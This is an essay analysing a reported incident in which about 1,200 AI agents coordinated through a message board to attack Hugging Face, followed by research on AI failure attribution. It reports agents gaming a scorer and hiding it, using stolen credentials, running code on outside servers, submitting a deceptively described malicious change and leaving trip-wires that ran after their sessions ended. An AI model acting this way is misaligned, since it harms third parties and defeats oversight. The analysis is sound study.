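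The investigators tested their timeline more thoroughly than most of their results. Any claim about who influenced whom depends on the order of events, because an agent cannot act on a message that has not been posted yet. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from occasions when an agent happened to see the time. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one by one, and estimating each from the others. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. This test gives more weight to parts of the transcripts where known times are close together, so OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions. The estimates for those were accurate to within a few minutes.

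The investigators checked other results much less. They did not examine in detail how an analysis agent had classified the agents' reasons for joining the attack. They sorted messages by type using simple text-matching rules, written largely by analysis agents, and looked at samples but did not inspect every rule. They expect most of the 351 matches for one type of message to be wrong.

The investigators also did not look at how agents' runs ended. One of them mentioned this gap in a reply to a reader of the report's LessWrong version, and added that the team had been more likely to look at agents' reasoning at points where the agents made large advances. The report's quotations are therefore probably more dramatic than an average transcript page.

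The investigators could not check some stories after they left OpenAI's offices. In one, an agent hesitates over an experiment that would probably ruin its own run, then seems to decide to go ahead. The analysis agent that wrote up the story did not make clear whether it had confirmed that the experiment took place. The investigators added the story after leaving, when they could no longer check the transcript, so they included it with a warning.

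### A project phase that was really an agent

The investigators caught several factual errors in the machine analysis. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early version of a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, told to search all the transcripts for anything interesting, made many claims that did not hold up, although it also found some real conflicts between agents.

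Someone who saw only the finished chart or the written comparison would have had little reason to suspect either of the first two errors, because a chart with missing data looks much like a complete one and invented differences can be as plausible as real ones. Wijk and colleagues expect that they missed other errors.

The investigators themselves misread the term "PHASEONE", which came up in messages and in agents' reasoning, as a phase of one of the large joint projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was a name. The agent that started the board had named itself after its task, which involved a program with "PhaseOne" in its title. A later agent with the same task took over its work and used a similar name. "PHASEONE" usually meant this second agent, which sent about 10% of the assignments.

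Mistaking the agent PHASEONE for a stage in the group's work was natural, because the log was full of assignments, teams and deadlines. A message to PHASEONE could then look like a report on a shared schedule when it was a reply to a particular coordinator. An account that kept the mistake might have credited the group with a plan it did not have and left out the agent that did much of the organising.

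### Three visits and three versions

Before the investigation, Cotra assumed that a few agents had broken out of their test environments separately, or that one agent had created several helpers. The investigators gradually came to see the incident as 1,200 separate agents working together, and they revised their account heavily as OpenAI gave them more transcripts.

The investigators had planned a single two-day visit. When it began on the evening of 29 July, they had about 80 transcripts and 150,000 board entries. During the visit, OpenAI provided about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, the full copy of the board. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

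When they returned on 5 and 6 August, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. They decoded files, estimated the times of events and mapped the kinds of messages agents sent. But they were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was, and they found signs that they were missing most of the relevant activity. Of 15 sampled messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three to an author in their set of transcripts. OpenAI later searched more carefully and traced six of the 15 to authors in the same set. Using a larger sample, OpenAI estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

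The investigators had told OpenAI what they needed to fill the gap, and on their third visit, on 15 and 16 August, they received a nearly complete set. They could now see which agents had written and read a message, so they could sort messages by project and work out how the large projects had developed. They also discovered the falsified entries and the meaning of "PHASEONE" on this visit. They then substantially expanded and revised the report again.

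From 285 transcripts, the investigators could already see that agents were helping one another. To judge how organised the agents were, the investigators had to know who had assigned work to whom and whether the recipient had acted on it. That evidence was in the individual transcripts, so their account of the group improved when they had better evidence about its members.

### Could people have done it without AI?

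Wijk and colleagues judge that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. The reading-time estimate supports this, since they could have read about two of the 1,300 transcripts in six days. One commenter on the LessWrong version concluded that, if incidents look like this, "we are incredibly dependent on the AIs to investigate".

Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors and produced much more useful write-ups. They are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

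A single reader would need decades to read all the transcripts. On the same assumption of 2 million tokens per transcript, 650 people could read two each in five weeks, but each person would know only what two agents had done. To find out what happened on the board, they would have to summarise their transcripts for one another, and someone would then have to summarise those summaries.

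## Does the need for summaries show that collective explanation is indispensable?

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had far better evidence about individual agents than historians usually have about the members of an army or a firm. They still could not work without machine-written summaries, and they still ended up writing about what "the board" did. This suggests an argument, which one could call the argument from practice:

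1. The log records every act of every agent.
2. Nobody can understand the log, or act on it, without a summary.
3. The summaries describe the group.
4. So collective-level explanation is indispensable.

The claim about the log is close to true. Apart from some gaps and falsified entries, the transcripts contain what the agents did, but they are less complete about why the agents did it. For example, each agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves a hack succeeded. Agents soon worked out how to compute the flags without hacking anything, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they spent days looking for ways to disguise what they had done. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check. Someone could read about the agents' belief throughout the transcripts without learning that it was false. A researcher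 also told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted work from strangers.

These omissions don't support the case for collective explanation, though. The omitted facts are about the test and the agents' training, and a reader who learned them would still know nothing about what the board wanted, if it wanted anything.

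### A short account without the group

A bigger problem is that a summary need not describe the group's aims. Here is a short account of the incident, based on what Wijk and colleagues found:

On the evening of 8 July an agent called PHASEONE10841, which had an impossible task, started a message board to ask for help. More than 50 agents found it within a few hours. About ten hours after the first message, another agent with the same task, PHASEONE, joined and later handed out hundreds of assignments. On 10 July an agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them. Early the next day it discovered that uploading a malicious dataset could make Hugging Face's server release unrelated data. Another agent reproduced this and posted the result, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to try it. That afternoon JAN183411 got its own code running on Hugging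 Face's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, mainly because they thought it would help them fool the scorer and because they were inclined to help other agents.

This account attributes aims only to individual agents. It uses counts, names the agents that mattered most, and traces a causal chain in which one agent's post gives the next a reason to act. Someone still had to condense about 1,300 transcripts to write it, so the investigators did need summaries, but they could have asked for summaries of this kind.

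An account like this can also cover how the agents organised themselves. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, the investigators found that 9 of the agents had received work that traced back to PHASEONE, often through other agents that had passed on parts of their own assignments. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 50%. But the claim is still about which agents gave work to which others, so a reader can check it without deciding whether the board had a mind.

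One could object that the account only appears to be about individuals. In *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered* (1968), the social theorist Steven Lukes arranged descriptions of a person by how much society they presuppose. We can describe someone's brain state without mentioning anybody else. Saying that someone has power or is cooperating presupposes some social setting, and saying that someone is voting, saluting or cashing a cheque presupposes elections, armies and banks. Individualists who refuse to use descriptions of this last kind have to give up most of the explanations that historians and sociologists offer, while those who use them have already built the institution into the description of the individual. Lukes called it a "futile linguistic purism" to insist that we talk about the bank-teller and never the bank.

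The short account does use such descriptions. PHASEONE could hand out assignments only because other agents treated its messages as assignments. It also made some long-running agents "recruiters", a role no agent can have by itself. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments likely to ruin their own tasks.

The philosopher Richard Miller, in *Methodological Individualism and Social Explanation* (1978), gives individualists a good reply, although he rejects their position for other reasons. He reads Watkins as restricting how we explain things, not which words we use. If people's beliefs about marriage explain a marriage custom, the explanation is still about individuals, even if marriage can't be defined without mentioning society. Similarly, an agent can act as a recruiter because it expects the others to treat it as one.

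Lukes is right that an account of the incident needs words for roles and relations, but this doesn't show that the account must also attribute aims to the group. An agent might volunteer for a risky experiment because it believes "the collective" wants a volunteer, and that belief would explain its action even if no collective wanted anything.

### Whose need is it?

Wijk and colleagues judged that their team of three could not feasibly have done a similar investigation without AI in the six days they had. Readers with more time or a larger memory would depend less on summaries, so the need for them might shrink as models become able to read more at once.

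AI readers, like human ones, currently need summaries of a log this size. The transcripts came to 2.6 billion tokens, on the earlier assumption about their length. The largest single input in the Diplomacy study was about 500,000 tokens, and a model with that capacity would have to read the transcripts in about 5,200 parts. Its capacity would have to double 13 times before it could take them all at once. The investigators' analysis agents had to divide the reading among subagents and then rely on one another's reports, as a large team of people would.

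People would still be needed even if a model could take in everything at once. An executive deciding whether to resume a company's tests can read only a few pages, however much the model has read. But the executive could ask the model narrow questions, such as who found the credentials, who used them first and which agents objected, and the model could return to the transcripts for each answer. A fixed description of "the board" is most useful when going back to the members takes a lot of work, which it no longer would.

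### Watkins and Elster

People may use Watkins's "half-way" explanations while they have nothing better. He thought social scientists reach "rock-bottom" only once they have "deduced an account" of the large-scale event from statements about individuals, which could cover their dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations with one another. In the passage that Lukes quotes, Watkins adds that the individuals may remain anonymous and that describing what is typical of them is enough.

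This makes individualism much easier to practise than the argument from practice assumes. An individualist doesn't have to report on 1,200 agents one by one. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same unreleased OpenAI model, so a statement about a typical agent here is probably more reliable than one about a typical voter. An individualist could say that agents of this model tend to join in when they have an impossible task and find others working on a way round it. Together with what was on the board by 11 July, this tendency largely explains why nearly all the agents already there joined the attack. It doesn't explain why PHASEONE became a coordinator and other copies of the same model did not, so for that an individualist would look at differences in the agents' situations, such as when each arrived and what it read first.

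As Miller points out, a rock-bottom explanation doesn't have to be the final one. One might explain a tribe's population by its marriage customs, and the customs by beliefs about incest, and still ask where those beliefs came from. Similarly, someone could explain the attack by the agents' readiness to help one another, then ask what in their training produced that readiness.

Individualists also don't have to be able to construct the explanation they believe in. Miller adapts an example from Watkins, in which a physicist says that the paths and speeds of individual molecules explain the damage a bomb does. The physicist may be right even though nobody could ever trace all the molecules. If so, people's inability to get through the transcripts shows only that they need something shorter, not that an account in terms of agents would leave anything out.

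Watkins thought his kind of explanation did not cover panicking crowds, in which people might react to one another automatically, without reasons of their own. When hundreds of agents quickly switched to Hugging Face, many wrote down why they were joining, and some noted that the attack was out of scope before going ahead. The speed of the switch might suggest an automatic reaction, but unless their written reasoning was only for show, the case is one that Watkins thought could be explained in terms of individuals.

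The social theorist Jon Elster set a stricter standard than Watkins's half-way explanations meet. He wrote in 1983 that "to explain is to provide a mechanism", by which he meant opening the black box and showing the cogs and wheels inside. This is close to what the analytical sociologists require. "The board wanted to know how the scorer worked, so it attacked Hugging Face" does not meet this standard, because it doesn't show how something the board wanted could lead a particular agent to upload a particular dataset.

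According to the log, an agent posted a method, another showed that it worked, and others read about it and expected to benefit. It is hard to see what saying that the board wanted something would add to this explanation. The investigators also mistook the agent PHASEONE for a project phase, which shows the risk of stopping before the explanation reaches individual agents.

### When more detail is not better

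Elster's demand can go too far. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (1992, online 2008) associates Elster with the common assumption that, other things being equal, a more fine-grained explanation is better. If that were true, it is unclear why anyone should stop at agents. Each message came from a model performing an enormous number of multiplications. A complete list of them would be much more detailed than "38148c posted the credentials because it thought they would help", but it would be useless to almost anyone who wanted to know why 38148c had posted them. Individualists about AI agents therefore already accept that a coarser explanation can be better, so they need some other reason for thinking that the agent is the right place to stop.

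Jackson and Pettit used the idea of program explanation to show what coarser explanations can offer. In their best-known example, someone heats water in a sealed flask until it boils and the glass cracks. A particular molecule struck the glass at the point where it gave way, but if that molecule had been elsewhere, another would have done the same. The boiling ensured that some molecule would crack the glass, without itself being a further impact alongside those of the molecules.

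Pettit, in *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, gives a compact definition. A higher-level property such as boiling has many possible realizers, which are the detailed arrangements that would each count as the water boiling. The property programs for an effect if the actual realizer brings the effect about and every other possible realizer would have done so too. If $R(H)$ is the set of possible realizers of the property $H$, and $R(E)$ the set of detailed events that would count as the effect $E$, this means that

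$$\text{for every } r \in R(H), \text{ } r \text{ would bring about some } e \in R(E).$$

This also answers the worry that group-level causes have nothing left to contribute. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a version of it about the mind: if events in the brain are enough to produce an action, a person's beliefs seem to contribute nothing. On Pettit's view, a higher-level property can be relevant, as the boiling was, without adding to what the lower-level causes do.

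The origin of the message board is a good case for collective explanation. One account is that the board existed because PHASEONE10841 posted a request for help. Another is that it existed because many agents with impossible tasks shared a store of software packages, where each could see what the others had fetched. Wijk and colleagues report evidence for the second account. Other agents in the same tests had started a different board elsewhere in the store about five hours earlier. Researchers at OpenAI also told Wijk and colleagues that these models had been improvising message boards since at least May.

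So if PHASEONE10841 had given up on the evening of 8 July, some group of agents would probably still have found a way to talk. Someone who knew only who sent the first message would be right about the actual cause but might draw the wrong lesson, for example that the company should find out what was odd about one agent. If they knew about the shared store, they would know to separate the agents.

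The evidence does not quite meet Pettit's definition, which requires that every possible way of realizing the property would have produced the effect. Two boards and a history of others make it likely, but not certain, that a board would appear. Pettit also distinguishes programming for an effect from making a difference to it, which also requires that the effect would be absent without the property. Some agents passed files to one another through outside services, so isolating the store might not have stopped them from communicating.

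A reader with unlimited time but only the log could not establish any of this, because the log covers what happened on 8 July and not what would have happened otherwise. To find that out, the reader would have to know how the agents behave in other arrangements, perhaps by running them again many times. A complete list of arrangements and outcomes would imply that boards tend to appear wherever agents with impossible tasks can see one another's downloads. But a reader who went through the list case by case, without stating what the cases had in common, would miss something true and important. This is the best argument that some descriptions above the level of the individual are indispensable in principle.

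The need for summaries supports descriptions of structure. Individualists can accept most of this, since Watkins allowed rock-bottom explanations to mention relations between individuals, and sharing a store is such a relation. Whether such an explanation counts as collective is then partly a question of labels.

Collective aims are harder to defend in this way. Whichever agent found a way into Hugging Face, others would have used it. We would expect this if the board's desire to understand the scorer programmed for the attack, but also if hundreds of agents each wanted to fool the scorer and all read the same posts. An aim of the board's own would have to predict something that the agents' separate aims do not. Daniel Dennett's account of when to ascribe aims and work on causal abstraction both suggest ways to test this.

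### What a perfect record leaves out

In the 1960s, the philosopher Arthur Danto argued that even a complete record of events omits something else. He imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens, including what people are thinking, and instantly writes it down. A log that includes the agents' written reasoning may be the closest anyone has come to producing such a chronicle.

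Danto argued that the chronicle would still be inadequate as history. In 1618 the Chronicler could record every detail of the defenestration of Prague, in which rebels threw officials out of a castle window. But the Chronicler could not write that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody yet knew there would be a thirty-year war. The Chronicler also could not record Isaac Newton's birth as the birth of a great scientist. Danto called descriptions like these narrative sentences. They describe an event by referring to later ones, and historians use them constantly.

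Investigators also use narrative sentences, such as "On 8 July PHASEONE10841 started the board that agents used to attack Hugging Face." Nobody could have known this that evening, even with access to every agent's reasoning, because no agent posted Hugging Face credentials there until 10 July. Calling it the "main" message board also takes hindsight. The other board was older, and this one became the main one only because agents went on to use it more.

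This is less of a problem for the individualist than it first appears. The Chronicler can't look ahead, but the investigators arrived on 29 July and could read the entries in any order. With enough time, they could have connected any two events in the finished log, and would have lacked only what happened after it ended. Danto's argument shows only that a full description of an event requires hindsight. Even a reader with unlimited time couldn't produce one by copying out what was known at the time.

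*What did Danto show?*, a recent philosophy paper, adds that people sometimes need new concepts as well as later events. Charles Darwin spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley in 1831 and did not notice the signs of glaciers all around him. It took him years to understand what they showed. Something similar can happen with a log. The investigators introduced the term "self-risking experiments" for cases in which an agent endangered its own task to get information for others. A reader without this concept could read every such case and see only agents breaking their own test environments.

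Danto thought a complete description of an event would have to place it "in all the right stories", which nobody can do because nobody knows the future. We have to choose which stories to tell, and he thought there was "an element of sheer arbitrariness" in the choice. One could introduce PHASEONE10841's first message as the start of the attack on Hugging Face, or as the start of five days of attempts to fool a scorer, none of which produced the general method the agents wanted. Both descriptions are true, though the first makes the agents sound much more formidable. The choice between them may be arbitrary, but someone can still check the truth of each against the log.

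It also doesn't follow that investigators have to tell a story. *What did Danto show?* points out that ordinary theories of causation can handle Danto's cases. On James Woodward's theory, roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. Someone using that theory can now say that the defenestration caused the Thirty Years War. Nobody could have said so in 1618, either by using the theory or by telling a story.

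Danto's argument also applies to individuals. Newton's birth is an event in one person's life. In the sales example, "C opened the file that would get it into the database" describes a single agent in terms of what happened later, so nobody could have written it at the time. If the need for such sentences proved that group agents exist, it would prove this even in cases that involve no group.

### A vote that the members' opinions do not settle

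Christian List and Philip Pettit make an argument specific to groups that form judgements of their own, such as courts and committees. Suppose A, B and C stop acting separately and agree to decide together whether to log in to the sales database. They all accept that they should log in if and only if the database has the figures they need and they are allowed to use the password. Each gives consistent answers about the two conditions and about whether to log in.

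| | Does the database have the figures? | May we use the password? | Should we log in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each member's views are consistent. By two votes to one in each case, the group holds that the database has the figures, that it may use the password, and that it should not log in. Yet everyone has agreed that if the database has the figures and the group may use the password, it should log in.

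A group that needs a coherent position therefore can't just take a majority on every question. It could vote on the first two questions and derive the answer to the third, in which case it would log in, even though two of its three members think it should not. It could also vote only on the third question, and the same opinions would then lead it to stay out.

Suppose they choose to vote on the first two questions, and suppose that C had held different views:

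| | Does the database have the figures? | May we use the password? | Should we log in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | Yes | No | No |
| Group | Yes, by 3 to 0 | No, by 2 to 1 | No, since both answers would have to be yes |

The members' judgements in the last column are the same as before, with A in favour of logging in and B and C against. But the group logged in last time and stays out this time. So even someone who knows the procedure can't work out the group's judgement about logging in from the members' judgements on that question alone. As List and Pettit put it, the group's judgement on a question generally depends on the members' whole sets of judgements across many questions.

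This is a problem for the kind of summary that individualists favour. A summariser that counted opinions in the first case would correctly report that two of the three agents opposed logging in, but the reader would not understand why the group logged in anyway. To understand that, the reader has to know that the group had a procedure and what the procedure led it to conclude.

Still, a reader with unlimited time could get the answer from the members. If $D$ is the majority's answer about the database, $P$ its answer about permission and $L$ the group's decision to log in, then under the chosen procedure

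$$L = D \land P,$$

which means that the group logs in only if both answers are yes. The members' votes give $D$ and $P$, and their agreement to follow the procedure supplies the rest. List and Pettit don't deny this. They hold that facts about group agents depend on facts about the members, but that we cannot "readily" reduce one to the other. For three agents and three questions, the reduction takes a minute. For 1,200 agents and 100 connected questions, there would be 120,000 answers to collect, and it would be much easier to talk about the group's position. That is a strong case for needing collective-level descriptions in practice. It is a weaker case for needing them in principle, unless one also thinks, as with the shared store, that the pattern across many possible sets of votes is something a reader ought to state.

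The argument also relies on the members voting sincerely. In the first case, B thinks the group should not log in but can see that the procedure will lead it to. If B pretends to believe that the database lacks the figures, the vote on that question becomes two to one against, and the group stays out. Someone who read only the votes would conclude that the group doubted the database had the figures. B's written reasoning might show that its vote was a tactic, and then the better explanation would be about B.

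List and Pettit's argument is the only one here that bears directly on whether groups can have attitudes of their own. It shows how a group that follows a suitable procedure can reach a judgement that most of its members reject. The agents on the message board developed some shared rules, using labels such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another's work on shared systems, though the rules sometimes broke down and agents came into conflict. These rules for stopping one another are not a procedure for combining judgements on connected questions. To apply List and Pettit's argument to the board, an investigator would have to find such a procedure in the messages and show that the agents followed it.

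### Who set the trip-wires?

According to Wijk and colleagues, the board "extracted information about the scorer" by getting agents to leave automated trip-wires. These were programs that an agent left behind when it submitted its task, and they sent information to the board after the agent had stopped running. The agent that set a trip-wire therefore could not learn anything from it, and others had to read the results.

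One could instead write that some agents left behind programs that reported on the scorer, and that other agents read the reports. A busy reader has a practical need for a short account, but this one is about as short as the version in which the board does the extracting, so the reader doesn't need that version. When a group does decide by a procedure like the one in the voting example, the short account may also have to include the group's decision.

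Someone with unlimited time wouldn't need either sentence, but would still need to know why the method could work at all. It worked because some agents kept running after others had finished, and because the agents had somewhere to leave messages. This fact about how the agents were arranged, together with the hindsight that Danto described, has the best claim to be indispensable in principle.

The original sentence also implies that the board got the agents to do it. PHASEONE might have assigned the work, or a recruiter might have pressured an agent that was about to finish. An agent might also have thought of it alone and told the others afterwards. We can find out which it was by looking at who asked whom, but not from the length of the log or from any of these philosophical arguments.

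## How often do AI accounts of agent transcripts get the facts wrong?

People usually rely on an AI to find out who asked whom in a log that nobody has time to read. How much they should trust it depends on the task. Models are good at spotting an obvious refusal. They are much worse at identifying the step that made a team of agents fail, and one of the best methods of 2026 still picks the wrong step almost half the time on a standard set of logs. They are even worse at identifying the type of mistake. Few researchers have measured the accuracy of whole summaries of agents' work, which are what most people read.

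### Finding a behaviour

The UK AI Security Institute ran nine models on 71 hacking challenges, ten times each, and examined the 6,390 transcripts to see whether the scores reflected the models' skill. Its researchers read some of the failed runs and noticed that one model kept refusing to take part. A text search found the model's stock apology in 30% of its transcripts. In many of these, 95% of the model's messages were versions of the apology, so a score based on those runs is weak evidence of whether the model can hack.

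To find less obvious behaviour, such as giving up or asking the user for help, the researchers had a language model label messages one at a time. By its count, three of the nine models behaved this way in 20% to 60% of their messages on a set of unsolved challenges. The researchers treated the labels as accurate to keep their write-up readable, but said it would be better to validate them. The difference between these three models and the others is probably real, because it is large and fits what people saw when they read transcripts, but the margin of error on the percentages is unknown.

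To find agents that cheat on its tests, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025) has three models read each transcript along with a list of known ways to cheat, examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating, and the intended solution. Each model gives its reasons, cites the relevant messages by number, and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counts cases with an average confidence of at least 5 in its published results. The intended solution probably helps a lot, because a reviewer can compare it with what the agent did, but someone investigating an incident rarely has anything like it. The confidence scores are the models' own estimates, so an average of 5 doesn't mean that half of the flagged cases are real.

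Dubois and colleagues did check their refusal scanner, but even the 99% agreement they found is not enough when a behaviour is rare. Suppose that an agent shares a password without permission in 20 out of 10,000 transcripts, and that a scanner catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other transcripts. It will flag 18 real cases and about 100 false ones, so the share of flagged cases that are real is only

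$$\frac{0.9 \times 20}{0.9 \times 20 + 0.01 \times 9{,}980} \approx 15\%.$$

This scanner classifies 99% of the transcripts correctly, but a scanner that never flagged anything would classify 99.8% correctly. If the model that writes the final report accepts every flag as correct, it will report password sharing in 118 transcripts, almost six times the true number.

Cutting transcripts into parts can make false flags more common. If a scanner reads each transcript in 100 parts and has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each part, about 63% of transcripts with nothing to flag will get at least one false flag, since $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$.

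Running three such scanners on whole transcripts and taking the majority verdict would leave about three false flags instead of 100 if the scanners made their mistakes independently. But they might all wrongly flag the same passages, such as agents discussing a password they were allowed to use, and then the vote would hardly help.

### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 logs, from 127 systems, in which teams of agents failed to answer a question. For each log, a model has to name the agent responsible and the step where it made the "decisive error".

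To define this error, let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if the run $\tau$ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run as it would have gone if agent $i$ had acted correctly at step $t$ and the later steps had followed on correctly. Agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ is decisive if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0,$$

which means that correcting it would have turned failure into success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

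Suppose the manager in the sales example treats the unauthorised login as the failure. If C had left the password alone, nobody would have got in, so C made the decisive error. B also used a password without permission, but did so later, so B doesn't count. The employee who left the password in a set-up note doesn't count either, because the definition covers only the agents' steps.

Three experts spent a total of 84 hours marking the logs, or about 27 minutes per log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers and settled these by discussion, so a model that disagrees with them isn't always wrong. Even so, models of the time matched the experts' answers at best 53.5% of the time when naming the agent and 14.2% when naming the step.

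Results have improved a lot since then. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model first maps which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where each problem came from and what it affected, and picks the decisive error. In one log, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings, and another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing that table with a second ranking. A later step reported the wrong count. DeFA followed the table to the faulty comparison and picked that step as the decisive error, as the experts had. Across all 184 logs, its best accuracy was 72.3% for identifying the responsible agent and 52.7% for identifying the step.

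*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several commercial models with simple prompts. It reported results separately for short logs, which average 9 steps, and long ones, which average 29.

| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
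| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The percentages come from only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so the difference between the two Opus models on the last measure is a single log. But every model found the right step less often in the long logs. In those, Opus 5 usually named the right agent but the wrong step, so a reader who checked its answer against the transcript would often find the right agent doing something else.

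GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading for the METR investigation, named the right agent in 16 of the 28 long logs and the right step in 7. The investigation's own error rate could be lower, because its analysis agents could search the transcripts repeatedly and trace messages to the agents that sent them. It could also be higher, because a transcript of millions of tokens is far longer than a log of 29 steps. Claims that a particular action caused what followed therefore need more checking than claims that an agent sent a particular message.

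Zheng and colleagues also found that small models may encode information about the faulty step that doesn't appear in their answers. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on a model's internal activity as it processed the logs. With Qwen 7B, an open model, the probe found the right step in 48% of short logs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. But the probe was trained on logs with the answers marked, and the prompted model was not. The probe may therefore have learned where errors usually occur, as well as how to read what the model had encoded about a particular log.

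### Planted errors

Because experts are slow and often unsure, researchers have built larger benchmarks by planting the errors themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes one of these, Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 failed runs. The benchmark's makers introduced an error at one step of each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed, so they know which step was responsible.

DeFA found the faulty step in 80.3% of a sample of 300 text runs from this benchmark. But simply giving a model the whole log and asking for the faulty step worked 70% of the time, compared with 18% for the same model and method on the original Who&When. So planted errors seem much easier to find.

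Xu and Gao (2026) found one reason in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, where they trained a simple program to pick out faulty steps from their wording. It scored each step separately, so it couldn't compare an agent's claim with earlier events. In the two Who&When Pro systems that record agents' reasoning, the program found 95% and 100% of the faulty steps from the reasoning alone.

In one of these systems, ALFAgent, the agents also stopped writing down their reasoning after the planted error, so always choosing the last step with reasoning identified the error 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao trained two open models on these runs, and both scored almost 100%. When they added plausible reasoning after the error, the accuracy of these two models fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points. Three models without this training found only 56% to 59% of the errors in the original runs. Xu and Gao tested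 two of the three with the added reasoning, and their accuracy fell by at most 9 points.

This makes other high scores harder to interpret. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes single-agent runs from its tests because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". Models may have mastered such runs or learned to recognise how the errors were planted.

Xu and Gao also tested models on AFTraj, a benchmark with 108 planted errors and 55 natural failures, which agents made on their own. The word-based program found the first faulty step for 66% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which could read everything up to the current step, did so for 64% and 55%. Differences between tasks may explain some of these gaps, because all of the coding failures were planted and most of the failures in tool-use tasks were natural. But results in a real investigation would probably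 be closer to those for natural failures.

Often more than one agent is at fault. In another benchmark, Aegis, models have to name every faulty agent in a conversation. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, scored 50.0% on micro-F1, a common measure that penalizes both blaming agents that weren't at fault and missing agents that were. Blaming every agent in every conversation scored 49.2%.

When Xu and Gao counted only exactly correct answers, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%, while blaming every agent scored 1.5%. The choice of score matters for summaries that describe a group's actions, because a measure that gives partial credit can hide wrongly assigned blame. If only agents B and C used a password without permission, the summary "The agents used a password without permission" wrongly blames agent A but still gets full credit for including B and C.

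### What kind of failure was it?

Investigators may care more about how a system tends to fail than about one faulty step. The best-known list of failure types is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. Its 14 types cover problems with system design, coordination between agents and checking the work. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* says that MAST draws on more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs and shows that poor coordination and design do as much harm as individual models' errors.

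Some of these failures have no obvious culprit. In the sales example, A assigned the work without saying what was off limits, B reported the locked database to the other agents but not to the manager, and C shared a password without checking whether anyone could use it. Different readers could reasonably call this a design problem, a coordination problem or a failure to check, but a count of failures by type will usually include only one of these labels.

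Models often misclassify even a single planted error. Who&When Pro has 18 types of error, 14 of which appear in its text runs. DeFA chose the right type at most 41% of the time, even though it found the right step about twice as often, and simpler methods were right 24% to 28% of the time. Random guessing among 14 types would be right about 7% of the time, so the models can partly tell the types apart. But a chart showing that 30% of an incident's failures were "coordination failures" could be badly wrong, even if every failure in it happened.

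### When the reader believes the agent

AI readers rely heavily on what agents write about their own actions. When Xu and Gao deleted the reasoning from the ALFAgent runs, the accuracy of the three models without special training fell from 56–59% to 11–15%. Relying on the reasoning helped in those runs because it often revealed the error, but it could lower accuracy if an agent wrote a misleading account of its actions.

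Wijk and colleagues found that their analysis agents often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a false, harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

The investigators then asked another analysis agent to review the episode. It suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, because the individual agent had approval from the board. But the other agents had no authority to approve an attack on Hugging Face. The second analysis agent had treated the group as able to give permission, which made the individual agent's conduct look better than it was.

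Wijk and colleagues worry that such write-ups gave them too charitable a picture of the agents' reasoning and exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. They didn't catch an analysis agent lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. The problem also goes beyond this incident. METR's May 2026 report, which they cite, had already found that AI agents showed significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. Changing the instructions helped somewhat.

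### Checking a whole summary

There is much less evidence about complete summaries. Anthropic's staff found 96% accuracy for short summaries of computer use, but that figure measured whether the summaries were good enough for judging harm. The Diplomacy study mostly tested whether hypotheses helped readers recognise behaviour.

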